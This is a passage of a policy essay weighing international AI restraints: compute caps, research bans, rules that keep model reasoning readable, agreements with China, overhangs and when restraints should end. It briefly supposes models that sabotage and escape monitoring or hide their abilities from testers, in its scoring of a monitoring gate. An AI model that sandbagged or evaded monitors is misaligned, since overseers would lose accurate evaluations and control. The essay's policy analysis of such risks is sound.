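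The dispute over Astra suggests a more serious problem. A restraint on a technique is easy to keep while nobody has much use for it, but that is little evidence that the restraint will last once somebody does.

### Doing both

Scher and colleagues would limit both compute and research because growth in one can offset limits on the other. A training run's effective size is its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose that, without restraint, compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, and that a cap would hold compute constant while a research ban would cut the yearly efficiency gain to 1.5-fold. Effective size would then grow threefold a year under the cap alone, 7.5-fold under the ban alone, and 1.5-fold under both.

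| Measures in force | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15-fold | 1.7 years |
| Research ban only | 7.5-fold | 2.3 years |
| Compute cap only | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Both | 1.5-fold | 11.4 years |

The same research ban gains about seven months without a cap and about seven years with one. The example probably exaggerates the difference, since a cap would slow research somewhat anyway. Still, a research ban makes little sense before a cap and much more sense after one. An architecture rule is meant to keep models readable, which is useful with or without a cap.

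Carlsmith adds a political reason for wanting both. If countries limit chips but can't verify each other's research, each will expect the other to keep improving its algorithms in secret and will do the same. The race would continue less visibly, and the suspicion could undermine the chip agreement too.

But he also thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research would be "extremely scary", much scarier than anything compute limits require. Negotiators who insist on both compute limits and bans on techniques may also end up with neither. Scher and colleagues do describe a staged version of their agreement, so the parties wouldn't have to accept everything at once.

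### No joint restraint

Danny Sawyer signed *Pacing the Frontier* but doubted that pacing would help. Carlsmith supports restraint but describes in detail how it could go wrong.

His main worry is concentrated power. Within one country, a regulator can approve a company's next model without building AI, much as the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them. Rival countries have no such neutral body. Washington would assume that whatever international inspectors learned about an American model would reach Beijing. The countries could avoid this by merging their work into a single project, or by letting one dominant country decide for everyone, but either would give very few people enormous power.

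Carlsmith notes that an unrestrained race could also concentrate power, so that risk is an objection to certain designs for restraint more than to restraint itself. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving the agreement an expiry date.

He also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. An agreement could in theory halt everyone's progress, but in practice it might let the country that is behind catch up.

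Delay could also mean more deaths, because safe superintelligence might save many of the roughly 60 million people (about 0.75% of the world's population) who die each year. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses how much an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures.

Other critics distrust the people asking for restraint. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

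These objections apply much more to some measures than to others. An international body that approves every large training run would have a great deal of power, while a few companies that keep their models' reasoning readable would gain very little. A country also loses little by giving up a technique that offers only a slight advantage. Someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's worries could still favour a narrow measure.

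### Which agreements with China are feasible?

In September, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by ambition. The New Indian Express describes four levels. The least ambitious is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, followed by an agreement between governments to test models for dangerous abilities before release. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and the fourth is a full pause.

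Amodei is much less confident about more ambitious agreements. *Silly* (2026), a blog post hostile to such agreements, quotes him as hoping that Trump and Xi could agree on the bioweapons ban when they met that month. He thought limiting the speed of AI progress would be "very difficult" because of the military incentives to move fast. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he called a global agreement on pace "unlikely".

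Both countries would give up little under a bioweapons ban, since they have already renounced biological weapons and neither wants terrorists to have them. The ban's weak point is detection. *Silly* asks how anyone would notice a breach, given that careful developers work on isolated networks. That is a fair objection to relying on the ban to stop a secret state programme, as the Soviet case showed. But the two governments could also require their companies' public models to refuse requests for help with such weapons, and testers could check compliance by submitting such requests.

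Testing before release is also fairly easy to check, but the parties would have to agree on what counts as dangerous. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds above which a model needs extra caution, but there is no common benchmark. A rule about release also would not cover what companies do internally. Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI argues that the world needs to restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment. In Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk suggests that research probably won't slow down but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, which would comply with a rule on release.

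The speed limit is the hardest measure to define. Amodei models it on SALT, but The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

Even evaluators with inside access struggle to measure speed. If a treaty had limited Anthropic to twice its speed of a year earlier, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would have fit both full compliance and a serious breach. Negotiators would have to limit something easier to measure, such as the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. Amodei has since included a speed limit among his five principles for legislation. Such a limit would be easier to enforce within one country, where the government can order companies to admit evaluators.

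A full pause is easier to define and check than a speed limit, because inspectors at a large data centre can more easily tell whether a training run is taking place than how much it speeds up research. Amodei's order mostly reflects how much each side would have to give up, so the pause, which requires the most, comes last. A government that mainly feared cheating might put the pause ahead of the speed limit.

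The New Indian Express also cites researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute who modelled a two-player race mathematically. In one of their scenarios, the leader pauses while the other player sprints to overtake. The trailing player stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it has fewer chips.

Amodei wants to combine pacing with tighter controls on chip sales to China. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. If the two-player model is right, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents would do more to bring China into an agreement than another round of export controls. The model is weak evidence about real governments, but sharing information about incidents takes little effort and would help at any of the four levels.

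### When is the right time to act?

Nobody can show early on that a new technique is dangerous, and by the time the evidence is clear, companies have built their products around it. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence an early ban needs. Let c be the cost of giving up a technique now, C the cost of giving it up after companies have adopted it, and p the chance that it turns out to be too dangerous to keep. Acting now costs c for certain, and waiting costs pC on average. Acting now is therefore cheaper if

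p > c/C.

If adoption makes an architecture ten times as costly to abandon, a 10% chance of danger is enough to justify an early ban. One participant in the neuralese discussion suggested a 25% chance, which would justify an early ban if waiting made the architecture more than four times as costly to abandon.

The calculation leaves out any harm the technique does before people notice and the chance that companies refuse to give it up, which are both reasons to act sooner. It also leaves out the risk that an early ban forbids the wrong thing, which is a reason to wait.

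A developer commits to an architecture when it begins a large training run, so the easiest time to restrict that architecture may pass within months. Compute becomes harder to control more gradually, as owners accumulate chips. Even someone who thinks compute limits matter more might therefore want to agree on architecture restrictions first.

A pause or slowdown may also be more useful if it comes later. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

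Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, takes this reasoning further. He would prefer a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. If that fails, he wants the companies that take the danger seriously to pause together for as long as their joint lead over everyone else allows. He wants them to wait until the last possible moment, when they can use AI on the brink of superintelligence for safety research. Alexander admits that this is dangerous. The companies would also have to know when the last moment had come, and if they had a two-month lead and misjudged it by two months, they would have no time left. Irving adds that promising a conditional pause may be harder for a company than simply pausing, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals will do.

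Governments can avoid part of this dilemma by building the means of restraint before deciding whether to use them, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". Some of the tools, such as chips that can prove their location, would take years to develop, and opinions can change much faster than that. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January 2026 Amodei considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. Eight months later he was calling for one. A government that waited for a similar change of mind before developing secure chips might want a limit years before it could enforce one remotely.

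Legislation is slow too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he therefore wants companies to set voluntary standards while lawmakers work. That would save time, but companies that act together would still face antitrust risks.

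### How much progress could a restraint store up?

An overhang is progress that builds up during a restraint and takes effect suddenly when the restraint ends. Suppose a cap holds training runs at today's size for three years. Chipmakers keep working as before, so the compute available for the largest run still grows fivefold a year. Methods improve twofold a year, more slowly than usual.

After three years, a training run at the cap is eight times as effective because methods have improved. If the cap then ends, developers can use 125 times as much compute, and effective compute jumps from 8 to 1,000 times its original level. Without the cap, it would have reached 3,375 times that level. The difference is only about five months of progress at the normal rate of 15-fold a year. Researchers have had three years to work on safety, but society then has to absorb most of the postponed progress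 within one generation of models.

The parties could spread the jump over three years by raising the cap fivefold a year instead of removing it. They could also slow chip production. If available compute only doubled each year, the final increase would be eightfold.

Other measures create overhangs too. A company that had cut capabilities research from 66% to 15% of its compute could reverse that almost overnight, giving its researchers 4.4 times as much computing power. If companies withheld new capabilities, as Musk suggested, the overhang would build up inside the companies, and the public might receive several generations of progress at once. The overhang from an architecture rule depends on how much better the forbidden method is and whether anyone has improved it during the ban.

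### When should a restraint end?

Some advocates want to keep a restraint until scientists can prove that further development is safe, or nearly all agree that it is. Carlsmith thinks such high standards could do harm, because people and civilisation face other dangers in the meantime. In his view, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the other risks that safe superintelligence would have removed in that time. For people alive today, those other risks are at most their average chance of dying, about 0.75% a year. For civilisation as a whole, he uses 0.1% a year for threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

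Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a fifth every year. The first year of delay lowers the risk by four percentage points. The yearly gain falls below 0.75 points after eight years, when the remaining risk is about 3.4%, and below 0.1 points after 17 years, when it is about 0.45%. Two people who agree about the danger could therefore disagree by nine years about when to stop waiting, because the one who gives more weight to future generations would keep waiting for smaller gains.

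Negotiators can't know these numbers in advance, but they could agree on a procedure. The restraint would run for a fixed period, and a new organisation would spend that time working out when development could safely resume. Countries could withdraw early only in extraordinary circumstances.

The United States and China might then reject the organisation's conditions, which is a problem whether the restraint lapses or continues by default. If it lapses, the country keener to resume can block a deal and wait, and if it continues, a country that benefits from holding its rival back can do the same. The treaty could instead let the cap rise by a fixed factor each year until the parties agree on something else, which would also reduce the overhang.

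Carlsmith prefers to repeat the decision at each new level of capability. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before moving up, and governments could adjust the standard if illegal projects were catching up. This would avoid a single big decision to lift the restraint, but the parties would have to work out how to share secrets with inspectors every time.

### Five measures compared

The table scores five measures from 0 (poor) to 2 (good) on the five tests for a joint restraint. High scores mean that complying is a small burden, that developers can't easily find a way around the measure, and that few parties have to join. The compute cap is high, at around 10²⁷ FLOP. The monitoring gate is Hubinger's test, which lets a company use a model only if monitors would catch it attempting sabotage. The scores are rough judgements, and several could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

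| Measure | Definition | Detection | Cost | Substitutes | Parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Compute reallocation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Monitoring gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Architecture rule | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Research ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The totals are a poor guide on their own, because a single bad score can prevent an agreement. The compute cap has the highest total, but its zero for cost helps explain why neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted one. Compute reallocation and the monitoring gate have no zeros, so they look like easier first steps. The architecture rule gets a zero for substitutes because models can become less readable in other ways.

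Several changes of assumption would alter this order:

- If an accident frightened both governments, the cost of a cap would look smaller compared with the danger. Its cost score would rise to 1, and it would come first with no zeros.
- If much smaller training runs turned out to be dangerous, the cap would have to fall to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would struggle to find violations and far more organisations could commit them, so its scores for detection and parties would drop to 0. Its total would be 3, below everything except the research ban.
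- If opaque recurrence made training ten times as efficient, the architecture rule's cost score would fall from 2 to 0. The monitoring gate would become more expensive too, since it would probably block the same models, and compute reallocation would be the easiest place to start.
- If models learned to hide their abilities from testers, the gate's detection score would fall to 0. It would then tie with the architecture rule, which inspectors can check without relying on the model's behaviour.
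- If a cap were already in force, inspectors reviewing large training runs could catch some forbidden methods, so the research ban's detection score would rise to 1. Its total would still be only 2, but in the earlier example it would now delay a hundredfold increase in effective compute by seven years instead of seven months.
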